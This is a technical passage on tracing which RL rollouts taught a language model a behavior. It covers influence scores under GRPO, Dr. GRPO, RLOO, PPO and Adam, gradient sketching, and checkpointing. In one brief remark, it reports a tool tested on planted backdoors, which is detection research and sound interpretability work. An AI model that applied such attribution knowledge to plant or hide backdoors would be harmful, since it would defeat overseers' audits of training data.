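### Rollouts with zero advantage

With a KL penalty in the loss, a rollout whose advantage is zero can still have a nonzero score. In the earlier GRPO example, every response mentions a goblin and every advantage is zero. If the policy gives the word "goblin" a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.3, the word has a weight of $-0.027$ in each response. Training on these rollouts therefore makes the word slightly less likely.

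For the three-answer policy, let the reference probabilities be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let $\beta$ be 0.04. A rollout of answer three with zero advantage has a KL weight of $0.04(2.5-1)=0.06$. Its dot product with the target is 0.98, so it contributes 0.059 to the score before multiplication by the learning rate. This contribution comes entirely from the penalty restoring the reference's preference for answer three, so it is not evidence that a reward taught the policy that answer.

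This situation may become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts for which every sampled response was correct kept growing during training. DAPO discards these groups of responses, but GRPO with a KL penalty still trains on them, and they affect the model only through the penalty.

In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the two parts of the GRPO weight to find out whether a given prompt was in a model's training data. They compare the trained model with its earlier version, looking for changes in its success on the prompt and in the probabilities of its responses. Detection worked best where success had changed, but it was still possible for some prompts that the model never solved. One possible reason is a KL penalty acting on zero-advantage rollouts, although the audit didn't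 isolate its effect.

### Reporting the reward and KL parts separately

Because a dot product can be split across a sum, a GRPO score divides exactly into a reward part and a KL part:

$$S_i^{\text{reward}}=\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{bT_i}\sum_\tau w(r_{i,\tau},A_i)\;g_{i,\tau}\cdot\nabla f,$$

$$S_i^{\text{KL}}=\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t\beta}{bT_i}\sum_\tau (u_{i,\tau}-1)\;g_{i,\tau}\cdot\nabla f.$$

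All ratios and gradients are from update $t$. Clipping does not affect the KL part because the penalty is outside the minimum in the objective. A rewarded token with a ratio of 1.3 therefore has zero reward weight but keeps its KL weight. If you store the dot product for each token, you can compute both parts from the same dot products. Otherwise, each part needs its own gradient calculation.

A ranking meant to find the rollouts whose rewards taught a behavior should use only the reward part of each score. The sum of the reward and KL parts is the figure to compare with the actual change in the target. If the reward parts total +0.30 and the KL parts total −0.12, the target should rise by about 0.18. The 0.12 difference shows how much the KL penalty reduced the behavior.

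The KL part is easier to interpret as a total for a step or prompt than for a single rollout. At a given position, the divergence depends on the policy, the reference and the preceding tokens. The sampled token is only used to estimate it, and code that computed the divergence over the whole vocabulary wouldn't need that token. Two rollouts can therefore have very different KL parts just because one contains an unlikely token.

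### Value loss and entropy

The full PPO objective has two more terms. One subtracts the squared error of the critic's value estimates, and the other adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. In the notation of Schulman and colleagues, with coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}-c_1\big(V_\theta(s)-V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s).$$

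If the critic is a separate network, its gradient doesn't involve the policy's parameters, so the value term adds nothing to the score. If the critic and policy share layers, a rollout with a surprising reward can change the policy through the error in its value estimate, whether its advantage reinforced or discouraged the response.

The entropy bonus acts on the policy's whole distribution at each point, regardless of which token was sampled. In the three-answer policy, its gradient has a dot product of 0.16 with the target, so it makes answer three, which is rare, more likely. A coefficient of 0.01 reduces this to 0.0016, compared with 0.98 for a rewarded answer three, but the bonus applies to every rollout at every update.

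Both terms can be scored separately, like the KL penalty. Shu and colleagues include them in the loss they use to compute a single score for each response. If the critic shares layers with the policy, a response could therefore pass their filter because of its value error, even if its reward pushed the policy away from the reference answers.

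## How group-normalized advantages change the scores

GRPO computes each response's advantage from the rewards of every response in the group, before clipping or a KL penalty modifies it. A rollout's score therefore depends on its *siblings*, the other responses sampled for the same prompt. This dependence is easiest to see at the first update of a round, when clipping is inactive, and without a KL penalty in the loss.

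### The GRPO advantage

For $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_j R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ from one another.

Many tasks have a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the mean is $p$. Correct responses are $1-p$ above it and incorrect ones are $p$ below it, so the variance is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. Dividing by its square root gives

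$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{incorrect}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The correct responses in a group always have the same total weight as the incorrect ones, so one success among eight responses counts as much as the seven failures combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO in this setting as a contrastive loss that compares correct responses with incorrect ones, using weights that depend on the success rate.

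Implementations differ slightly. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller. This doesn't affect a ranking if all groups have the same size, but it changes the prediction of how far the target will move.

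### Groups with equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every response in the group gets a score of zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) call such a group silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the policy solves a problem with probability $q$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses is silent is $q^G+(1-q)^G$. With a 90% success rate and eight responses, this is 43%.

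To estimate how common silent groups are, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems for which an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates over 64 attempts are available. They found that 44% of groups would be silent with eight responses per problem, and 17% with 64. On about 11% of the problems, the model succeeded in either all of its attempts or none, and a larger group wouldn't help with those.

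The proportion of groups with identical rewards can be higher in real training. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts produced responses with different rewards. In such a run, an investigator can skip the gradient calculations for the rollouts from the other prompts. A step's total gradient tends to be larger when more of its groups have varied rewards.

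A rollout's score is always relative to its siblings, and when rewards are graded, the siblings' rewards can reverse the score's sign. For example, a response with a reward of 0.7 has an advantage of 1.73 if its three siblings all received 0.5, and $-1.73$ if they all received 0.9.

The size of the reward gap makes no difference in these examples because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so a small reward can have a large effect. In one experiment in *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a model earned 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.05 for following the answer template. Each group had 32 responses. If all 32 answers were wrong and only one followed the template, the formula would give that response an advantage of $\sqrt{31}\approx5.57$, the same as the only correct answer would get in a group with no template reward.

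This matters for tracing unintended habits because once a policy solves a problem every time, its responses all earn the same reward for correctness, and a small bonus for style can determine the whole advantage. A reward that looks negligible next to the main one may therefore dominate the scores late in training.

### Success rate and the influence of a group

Let $d_i$ be the dot product of response $i$'s plain gradient with the target's gradient. With right-or-wrong rewards, the group's average score, before multiplication by the learning rate, is

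$$\frac1G\sum_iA_i\,d_i=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar d_{\text{correct}}-\bar d_{\text{incorrect}}\big),$$

where the bars mark averages over the correct and incorrect responses. The formula follows from the two advantages above, since $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $(1-p)\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ both equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Bay and Yearick prove the corresponding identity for the update itself, at any group size.

Cen and colleagues derived the same factor, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, when they asked why reinforcement learning improves some language models much more than others. They used a first-order approximation in the style of TracIn to calculate how one update on a group changes expected reward on other problems. The influence is zero when none or all of the group's responses are correct. The factor peaks at 0.5 when half are correct, and it is 0.33 when one of eight is. That one correct response has 2.65 times the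 weight of a correct response in an evenly split group, but its group's factor is only two-thirds as large.

Descriptions of GRPO often confuse the size of the rarer outcome's advantage with the average size of the advantages in a group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true only for responses with the rarer outcome in their group. The average size of an advantage is 0.66 when one response in eight is correct and 1 when four are.

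The other part of the formula, the difference in alignment between correct and incorrect responses, can matter more than the success rate. Cen and colleagues prepared models for reinforcement learning by adding examples of reflection, subgoal computation and information analysis to their supervised training data. On a synthetic arithmetic benchmark, reinforcement learning then raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 46.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points without the added examples. The prepared model gave both correct and incorrect responses to more problems, and its response groups also had greater estimated influence on other problems.

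Choosing problems by success rate alone did not produce this improvement. When Cen and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model solved one to seven times out of eight, training went no better than on the unfiltered set. They point out that success rates change during training and that filtering does not improve gradient alignment. The comparison doesn't isolate alignment, because the added examples also changed the starting model in other ways. Still, the result is a good reason not to substitute a group's success rate for its score.

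### Variants without the normalization

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO biases training by dividing by the group's standard deviation and by each response's length. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, so the advantage is $R_i-\mu$, which is $1-p$ for a correct response and $-p$ for an incorrect one.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, multiplies all the scores in a group by the same number. This preserves their order within the group but can change the order between groups. Suppose one rollout is the only correct response in a group of eight and has a dot product of 0.4 with the target, while another is one of four correct responses in a different group of eight and has a dot product of 0.8. Their scores are 1.06 and 0.80 under GRPO, but 0.35 and 0.40 under Dr. GRPO, which reverses the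 ranking.

How much this matters across a whole run depends on the group size. For very large groups, Bay and Yearick calculate that Big-Math problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the figures were 17.0% and 14.3%, because many of the groups for these problems produced no gradient. The simulation represented each problem by a single parameter, so gradients from different problems could not interact as they do in a language model.

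*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that removing the standard deviation gives less weight to problems with many failures and a few successes, even though those successes may be valuable. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached a mean success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

Removing the length normalization can reorder scores within a group. GRPO averages the token gradients of each response, whereas Dr. GRPO sums them and divides by a constant. The table gives the scores, in two cases, of two incorrect responses that each have an advantage of $-1$. One response is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000, and Dr. GRPO's constant is 1,000.

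| Where the dot product comes from | GRPO, short / long | Dr. GRPO, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Every token contributes −0.1 | 0.100 / 0.100 | 0.010 / 0.100 |
| One phrase contributes −3 in total | 0.030 / 0.003 | 0.003 / 0.003 |

Under GRPO, a phrase has less influence when the rest of the response is longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this encourages long wrong answers, because each token in them receives a smaller penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's responses kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were substantially shorter. Someone looking for the source of this growth in the reward signals might not find it, because the loss formula was part of the cause.

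The same problem can affect PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided by response length, although the published PPO objective does not. Scores for runs that used these implementations also need to be divided by response length.

Another variant, RLOO, subtracts the average of the *other* responses' rewards from each reward. Bay and Yearick, as well as Liu, Chen and colleagues, show that this advantage is Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. If all groups are the same size and both methods treat length the same way, the two advantages give identical rankings.

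### Rare successes and lucky guesses

GRPO gives a rare success a large weight whether the policy reached the answer through sound reasoning or luck. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 in either case. Wang and colleagues use the term *spurious advantage* for the part of the weight that comes from guessing.

On a four-option multiple-choice question, guessing would produce four correct answers out of 16 on average. A group with only one correct answer is doing worse than chance, so that answer is poor evidence of reasoning. If a policy reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, it is right 32.5% of the time, and fewer than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues estimate, assuming uniform guessing, that luck accounted for 53% of a small untrained model's correct answers on one five-option benchmark.

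SignBalance, the proposed remedy, gives every correct response the same weight and scales the penalty on incorrect ones so that the two sides balance. A model trained with it averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO, and most of the improvement came on questions with few possible answers. But DAPO, which keeps GRPO's advantage formula, averaged 36.3% in the same comparison, so the results don't establish that lucky guesses were GRPO's main problem.

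The large score of a lucky guess is correct as attribution, because the update did push the policy strongly toward that response, but it shouldn't be read as evidence that the response contained something worth learning. Grading errors can cause the same confusion. If a faulty grader rejects one of 16 correct answers, that answer has an advantage of $-3.87$. Ranking by score tends to put both lucky guesses and misgraded answers near the top, so it helps to list each rollout's advantage and its group's success count beside the score.

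### How siblings affect one another

Each advantage depends on all the rollouts in the group, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Removing one response therefore also changes the other responses' terms, and that change can be large.

Take a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Let the plain dot product with the target be 1 for the success and $-0.2$ for each failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 and $-0.577$. The success has a score of 1.73 and each failure has a score of 0.115, for a total of 2.08. (These are sums, without division by group size or multiplication by the learning rate.)

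If we remove the success and recompute the advantages, the three remaining rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the total falls by the full 2.08, which is more than the success's own score of 1.73. If we instead remove one failure, the success's advantage drops to 1.41 and the other two failures' advantages become $-0.707$. The total falls by 0.38 to 1.70, and this drop is about three times the removed failure's score. Most of it comes from the success, whose reward stands out less in the smaller group.

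The gap between score and removal effect depends on the baseline:

| Advantage | Score of the success | Loss if removed | Score of one failure | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | 2.08 | 0.115 | 0.38 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| RLOO | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.067 | 0 |

Dropping the standard deviation reduces the coupling but doesn't remove it, because the mean still depends on every reward. Under RLOO, removing a failure makes no difference in this example, because the success's baseline stays at zero and the other two failures compensate for the missing one. Dr. GRPO and RLOO rank the four responses identically but predict different effects from removing one.

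Even the sign of the removal effect can depend on the code. If the code averages over the remaining responses, removing one failure raises the group's contribution from $2.08/4=0.52$ to $1.70/3=0.57$. The failure had a positive score because it promoted the behavior in the actual update, but training without it would have promoted the behavior more.

A rollout with a score of zero can also affect the update. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO variant that trains only on responses with positive advantages. The failures in the example would then have no gradient term and no score. But they would still affect the success's advantage, and removing one would lower the success's score from 1.73 to 1.41.

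### Fixed advantages and whole groups

Holding the advantages fixed corresponds to an experiment in which the training code computes all four advantages as usual, then leaves one failure's term out of the loss. That failure's reward still counts toward the mean and standard deviation. To first order, the total drops by that failure's score, 0.115. Deleting the response before computing the advantages is a different experiment and gives a different result. A test of TracIn on GRPO rollouts needs to specify which experiment it performs, because otherwise a correct score may look like a bad prediction.

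*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses a similar separation in training. It inserts an unwanted trajectory into a group so that the model will learn to avoid it, but computes the mean and standard deviation from the real rollouts alone, so their advantages don't change. If the inserted trajectory were included in these statistics, it could give nonzero advantages to the rollouts in a silent group. For example, four responses with rewards of 0 have advantages of 0, but adding a fifth with a reward of 1 changes the original four advantages to $-0.5$.

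Even with fixed advantages, individual scores can be hard to interpret because they include whatever the siblings have in common. Suppose the target and all four responses in the worked example are about poetry, and this shared topic raises every dot product by 1. The success now scores 3.46 and each failure scores $-0.46$. The failures appear to have suppressed the behavior, although the total is still 2.08 because the advantages add up to zero.

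One solution is to subtract the group's average dot product before multiplying by the advantage. The scores are then 1.56 for the success and 0.17 for each failure, with or without the shared topic. These centered scores are better for judging what distinguished a response from the others in its group, but they no longer predict the effect of removing a single term from the loss.

Scoring the whole group avoids both difficulties, as long as the code doesn't also normalize advantages across the batch or change the batch's denominator. It is better for deciding which prompts to drop from a round, or for finding the prompts through which the model learned a habit from a reward signal. Individual scores are more useful once the influential groups are known. One can then read the high-reward and low-reward responses side by side, since the update reinforced the difference between them.

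## Computing the scores: checkpoints, compressed gradients and Adam

Computing a score requires the gradients of the rollout and the target at the parameters of one particular update. Each gradient has as many entries as the language model has parameters, and training overwrites those parameters at every update. Scores can therefore be computed after training only from a log detailed enough to reconstruct the gradients or from compressed copies of the gradients saved during the run.

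### What to record

The PPO buffer that Hu and colleagues describe already holds much of this. Each record contains the state, action, reward, log-probability at sampling, value estimate and advantage. Training code normally discards the buffer after each round, so someone has to save it. For a language model, a usable log contains:

- the prompt and response as token numbers, because converting text back into tokens can give a different sequence
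- each token's log-probability at sampling, and its weight at every update after clipping and any KL penalty
- the advantage and the reward, split by reward signal
- the rollouts in each minibatch, in order
- the learning rate, and any factor by which the code shrank the batch gradient
- the parameters and the optimizer's internal state at regular checkpoints

Many training programs cap the length of the batch gradient, and it is easy to overlook this when computing scores. In Hu and colleagues' control tasks, the cap is 0.5. If the gradient has a length of 2, the cap reduces every rollout's effect to a quarter under SGD, so the scores for that update must also be multiplied by 0.25.

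Checkpoints take much more storage than text. For 16,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the token IDs and sampling log-probabilities take about 128 MB. The parameters of a 1.5-billion-parameter model take 6 GB as 32-bit numbers, and Adam stores two more numbers per parameter, bringing each checkpoint to 18 GB. Twenty such checkpoints take 360 GB, and saving one for each of 1,000 updates would take 18 TB.

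### From a saved rollout to a score

To score a rollout, we load the parameters from just before its update and run the model over the saved prompt and response. This gives the log-probability of every token without new sampling. We multiply each log-probability by the token's saved weight, treating the weight as a constant, and add the products with the same length normalization as the training loss. One backward pass then gives the rollout's weighted gradient, and another gives the target's gradient at the same parameters. The dot product of the two gradients, scaled by the learning rate and batch size, is one term of the basic SGD score, which sums these terms over the rollout's updates.

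The rollouts' gradients should average to the batch gradient that the training code computes, and this is worth checking. Anyone who has the parameters from before and after the update can also compare predicted and actual changes, as Pruthi and colleagues did on MNIST.

*dattri* (Deng, Li et al., 2024) is an open-source library that already implements TracInCP, a one-checkpoint version of it, and random projection. The target can differ from the training loss, but the user would still have to supply the rollout weights. In the paper's benchmark, TracIn's correlation with leave-one-out effects was close to random on neural networks, so a correct implementation may still predict the effect of deleting a rollout poorly.

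If the parameters from just before an update are missing, one can recover them by starting from an earlier checkpoint and repeating the updates in between with the logged rollouts. This skips the sampling, which saves more time when responses are long. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Sampling a batch took 320 seconds and the forward and backward pass took 36, so repeating the updates alone would take about a tenth of the original time. In Hu and colleagues' language-model experiment, with 30-token responses, generation and scoring took under 2 seconds per round and optimization took 86, so skipping the sampling would save almost nothing. Repeated updates can drift from the original run because of small numerical differences, and comparing the result with the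 next saved checkpoint shows how far.

### Random projection and CountSketch

Storing full gradients is impractical for most projects. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, with four prompts per step and four responses per prompt. It produces 16,000 rollouts, and storing a 6 GB gradient for each one takes 96 TB. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduces the total to 4.2 GB.

The compression has to preserve dot products, though not the gradients themselves. Random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix $R$, which has $d$ rows and one column per parameter. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/d$, then for any two gradients $a$ and $b$,

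$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Ra)\cdot(Rb)\big]=a\cdot b.$$

The random error is roughly $1/\sqrt d$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths. On the cosine scale, it is about 0.09 for $d=128$ and 0.004 for $d=65{,}536$. Nautiyal uses the larger size because an error of 0.09 would be about as large as the signal. Scores are least reliable for pairs of long, nearly perpendicular gradients, because the error grows with their lengths while the true dot product is small.

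The matrix itself is a problem at this scale. With 65,536 rows and 1.5 billion columns, it would take about 393 TB, four times as much as the gradients it is meant to compress. CountSketch, the method Nautiyal uses, needs no stored matrix. A hash function assigns each parameter $j$ to one of $d$ buckets, $h(j)$, and gives it a sign $\sigma(j)$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Each bucket holds the signed sum of its entries:

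$$s_k=\sum_{j:\,h(j)=k}\sigma(j)\,g_j.$$

The gradients $(3,1,-2,4)$ and $(1,2,0,1)$ have a dot product of 9. Suppose entries one and three go in one bucket and entries two and four in another. If all the signs are positive, the sketches are $(1,5)$ and $(1,3)$, with a dot product of 16. Flipping the sign of entry three, entry four or both gives 20, $-2$ and 2 respectively. The four results average 9. With only two buckets, any single result is nearly useless, but the error shrinks as the number of buckets grows.

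Every rollout and target must use the same hash function. Sketching is linear, so one can multiply a sketch by an advantage afterwards or add up the sketches of a whole group. A sketch also covers all the parameters, unlike an earlier version of Nautiyal's code, which kept only the first 65,536 entries and missed the planted word entirely.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues instead discard a random subset of the gradient's entries and project the rest. In their tests, this preserved the ranking of dot products better than projecting the full gradient, which they attribute to less numerical noise. They then rank prompts by cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the compressed gradients. This keeps response length and success rate from dominating the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the target.

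### Ghost dot products

For many layers, the dot product doesn't require forming either gradient. When a layer multiplies an internal vector $h$ by a weight matrix, one token's gradient for that matrix is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such matrices reduces to

$$(\delta h^\top)\cdot(\delta'h'^\top)=(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h').$$

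The last-layer formula used earlier to compare tokens in different contexts is a special case of this identity, which Pruthi and colleagues used in 2020 to speed up TracIn on fully connected layers. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls its version the "ghost dot-product". When both examples are in the same batch, it takes the vectors from the backward pass that training already performs.

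With a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, each gradient has 4.2 million entries, whereas the ghost method needs only two dot products of 2,048 numbers. For whole responses, however, the gradient is a sum over tokens, so the calculation covers every pair of tokens:

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{\tau'}(\delta_\tau\cdot\delta'_{\tau'})\,(h_\tau\cdot h'_{\tau'}).$$

The advantage for this matrix, measured in multiplications, disappears once both responses reach about 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Hu and colleagues' influence calculation took only 2.15 seconds per round, partly because their responses were much shorter. They ran it only at each round's starting parameters.

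If there is just one target, forward passes on the rollouts are enough. Moving the parameters a small distance $s$ along the target's gradient changes each rollout's weighted log-probability, and dividing that change by $s$ gives approximately the same dot product. In low-precision arithmetic, however, rounding errors can be larger than the change.

### Replay or logging during the run

Computing ghost dot products doesn't save the gradients, so the results can't be used to answer a question that someone thinks of later. Investigators usually notice a strange habit only after training has ended, so the main choice is whether to save finished scores, save gradient sketches or plan to recompute the gradients.

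| Method | Storage for 16,000 rollouts, each used once | New targets after training |
|---|---|---|
| Save finished scores | 64 KB per target | No |
| Save sketches | 4.2 GB, plus checkpoints | Yes |
| Replay from 20 full checkpoints | 360 GB | Yes |

Saved sketches still require checkpoints, because the new target needs a gradient at the parameters where the rollouts were used. With sketches, the investigator avoids recomputing 16,000 rollout gradients for each saved set of parameters, and the sketches come from the exact updates. But the loss can't be changed after they are saved, so separating its reward and KL parts later requires a saved sketch of each. Replay is slower but can correct a mistake in the weights if the log has the original text.

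Nautiyal's *Traceprop* (2026) is a tool for saving sketches during ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It collects $\delta$ and $h$ from the training backward pass, projects each with a small random matrix, and combines the results for every example without forming a full gradient. With LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, the tool added 2.6% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% to that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Most of the 2.6% came from curvature statistics that TracIn doesn't use, and logging the gradients alone added 0.9%. In tests on planted backdoors and wrong labels, gradient attribution did no better than ranking examples by gradient size.

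### What is lost between checkpoints

When the exact parameters are unavailable, TracIn has to use the nearest checkpoint instead. The three-answer policy shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose training rewards answer three with an advantage of 1 in each of ten rounds, at a learning rate of 0.1. The answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.42, and its log-probability rises by 0.745.

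| Parameters used for the gradients | Sum of the ten scores |
|---|---|
| Those at each rollout's own update | 0.757 |
| Checkpoint before the ten rounds | 0.980 |
| Checkpoint after the ten rounds | 0.508 |
| Average of the two checkpoints | 0.744 |

Using the earlier checkpoint overstates the total by about 30%, and using the later one understates it by a third. Averaging the two nearly removes the error here because the dot product falls steadily. But the average gives all ten rollouts the same score, even though the first and last score 0.098 and 0.055 at their own updates. Averaging would also fail if the behavior appeared and vanished between the two checkpoints.

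Pruthi and colleagues compared checkpoint scores with step-by-step scores on MNIST. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint. Using several checkpoints improved the correlation further, especially when they came from periods where the loss was falling quickly. They recommend saving checkpoints more often during those periods and avoiding both the unstable start of training and the end, where gradients are tiny.

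In GRPO, the frequency of the behavior is a better guide than the loss for deciding when to save checkpoints. Without a KL penalty, the loss is zero at the start of every round because the advantages in each group add up to zero. If the behavior's frequency rises from 5% to 40% between two checkpoints, that interval is the one to replay in detail.

### Why Adam breaks the simple dot product

Perfect checkpoints still give the wrong score if the formula assumes SGD and the run used Adam, as most language-model training does. Let $\hat g_t$ be the batch gradient of the training objective at update $t$. Adam computes

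$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,\hat g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,\hat g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

with the squares and divisions taken separately for each parameter. The hats on $m$ and $v$ mark a correction for their starting values of zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant.

The running average $m_t$, called momentum, spreads a rollout's contribution over many updates. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as $m_n=(1-\beta)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta^{n-k}g_k$. With the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$, a gradient has a weight of 0.1 in its own update, 0.09 in the next and 0.081 in the one after. The first ten updates apply about 65% of the total. In a run with one update per round, 90% of a rollout's contribution therefore comes in later rounds, mixed with the gradients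 of newer rollouts. If the rewards within each group of a batch are equal and there is no KL penalty, the batch gradient is zero, but Adam still moves the parameters because of momentum from earlier batches.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ changes the direction of the update and can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a rollout's weighted gradient is $(1,-0.1)$ and the target's is $(1,2)$. The dot product is 0.8, so the rollout appears to promote the behavior. If recent gradients have had a typical size of 1 for the first parameter and 0.05 for the second, Adam rescales the rollout's gradient to $(1,-2)$, and the dot product becomes $-3$.

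The overall scale of the scores is also wrong. *CreditFilter* (2026), a paper on token weights in reinforcement learning, proves that multiplying every gradient in a run by the same positive constant leaves Adam's updates unchanged when $\varepsilon$ is zero and gradient norms aren't clipped. Doubling all the advantages would therefore double the simple scores without changing the training run. Scaling that starts partway through a run does change the updates, because $v_t$ still reflects the old scale.

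### Correcting the score for Adam

One correction treats the actual values of $v_t$ as fixed, just as the basic score treats advantages. Let $D_s$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon)$. Apart from the correction for the zero start, and with the advantage as the only weight, the score becomes

$$S_i^{\text{Adam}}(f)=\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\ \sum_{s\ge t}\frac{\eta_s(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^{\,s-t}}{b}\,A_i\;g_i(\theta_t)\cdot D_s\nabla f(\theta_s).$$

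The inner sum accounts for how momentum carries the rollout's gradient into later updates, and it can stop after a few dozen of them. To first order, these scores add up to the change in the target, except for the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly and isn't attributable to any rollout. Old sketches remain usable because one can apply $D_s$ to the target's gradient before sketching it. This requires $v_s$, which is why one should save the optimizer's state.

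*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also holds the optimizer's earlier state fixed. Its method is close to TracIn, since the first-order SGD version of In-Run Data Shapley adds up the same gradient dot products. It approximates Adam's scaling with a linear function, so that a ghost dot product works again, and keeps about 95% of normal training throughput. The corrected scores had a correlation above 0.99 with actual changes in the model's performance, compared with about 0.74 for SGD-based scores. In another test, SGD-based scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with true marginal contributions. How poorly SGD-based scores do depends on the test, but the correction helped in both.

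Holding $v_t$ fixed gives each rollout a share of the actual update. Predicting what would happen without the rollout is harder, because its gradient also contributed to $v_t$. At Adam's first update, $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the sign of the batch gradient. A rollout that supplied 10% of one parameter's gradient gets 10% of the credit for that parameter's movement, but removing it would leave the sign, and therefore the movement, unchanged.

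### How well the correction predicts retraining

Deng and colleagues address this harder problem by comparing attribution estimates with retraining. They separate three sources of error. Config-level error arises when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, such as its optimizer or learning-rate schedule. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations such as the first-order expansion, and system-level error comes from rounding and other numerical variation in the hardware. They find that assuming the wrong optimizer is the dominant config-level error and that system-level error is relatively small.

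Their correction, AdamW-influence, is for AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay. It removes an example from one batch gradient and works out the resulting changes in $m$, $v$ and the parameters. For one parameter to which the example contributed $r$, and without the correction for the zero start or $\varepsilon$, the example's effect on the immediate step is

$$\eta\left[\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,r}{\sqrt v}-\frac{(1-\beta_2)\,m\,\hat g\,r}{v^{3/2}}\right].$$

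The second term is subtracted because a larger gradient also increases $v$, which makes Adam's steps smaller. With $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and a steady gradient, this term is only 1% of the main term, but it fades over about a thousand updates, compared with about ten for the main term. AdamW-influence estimates the effect on the final model by carrying all three changes through the remaining training steps, with the later data held fixed.

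This rules out ordinary random projection, which mixes parameters that the method must rescale separately at every step. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of parameters and average the results over several subsets. The method takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence, the baseline that assumes SGD.

They tested both methods by removing an example from a single update, repeating the rest of training, and measuring the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects. The table shows the results at the lowest and highest learning rates for two language models trained with AdamW.

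| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
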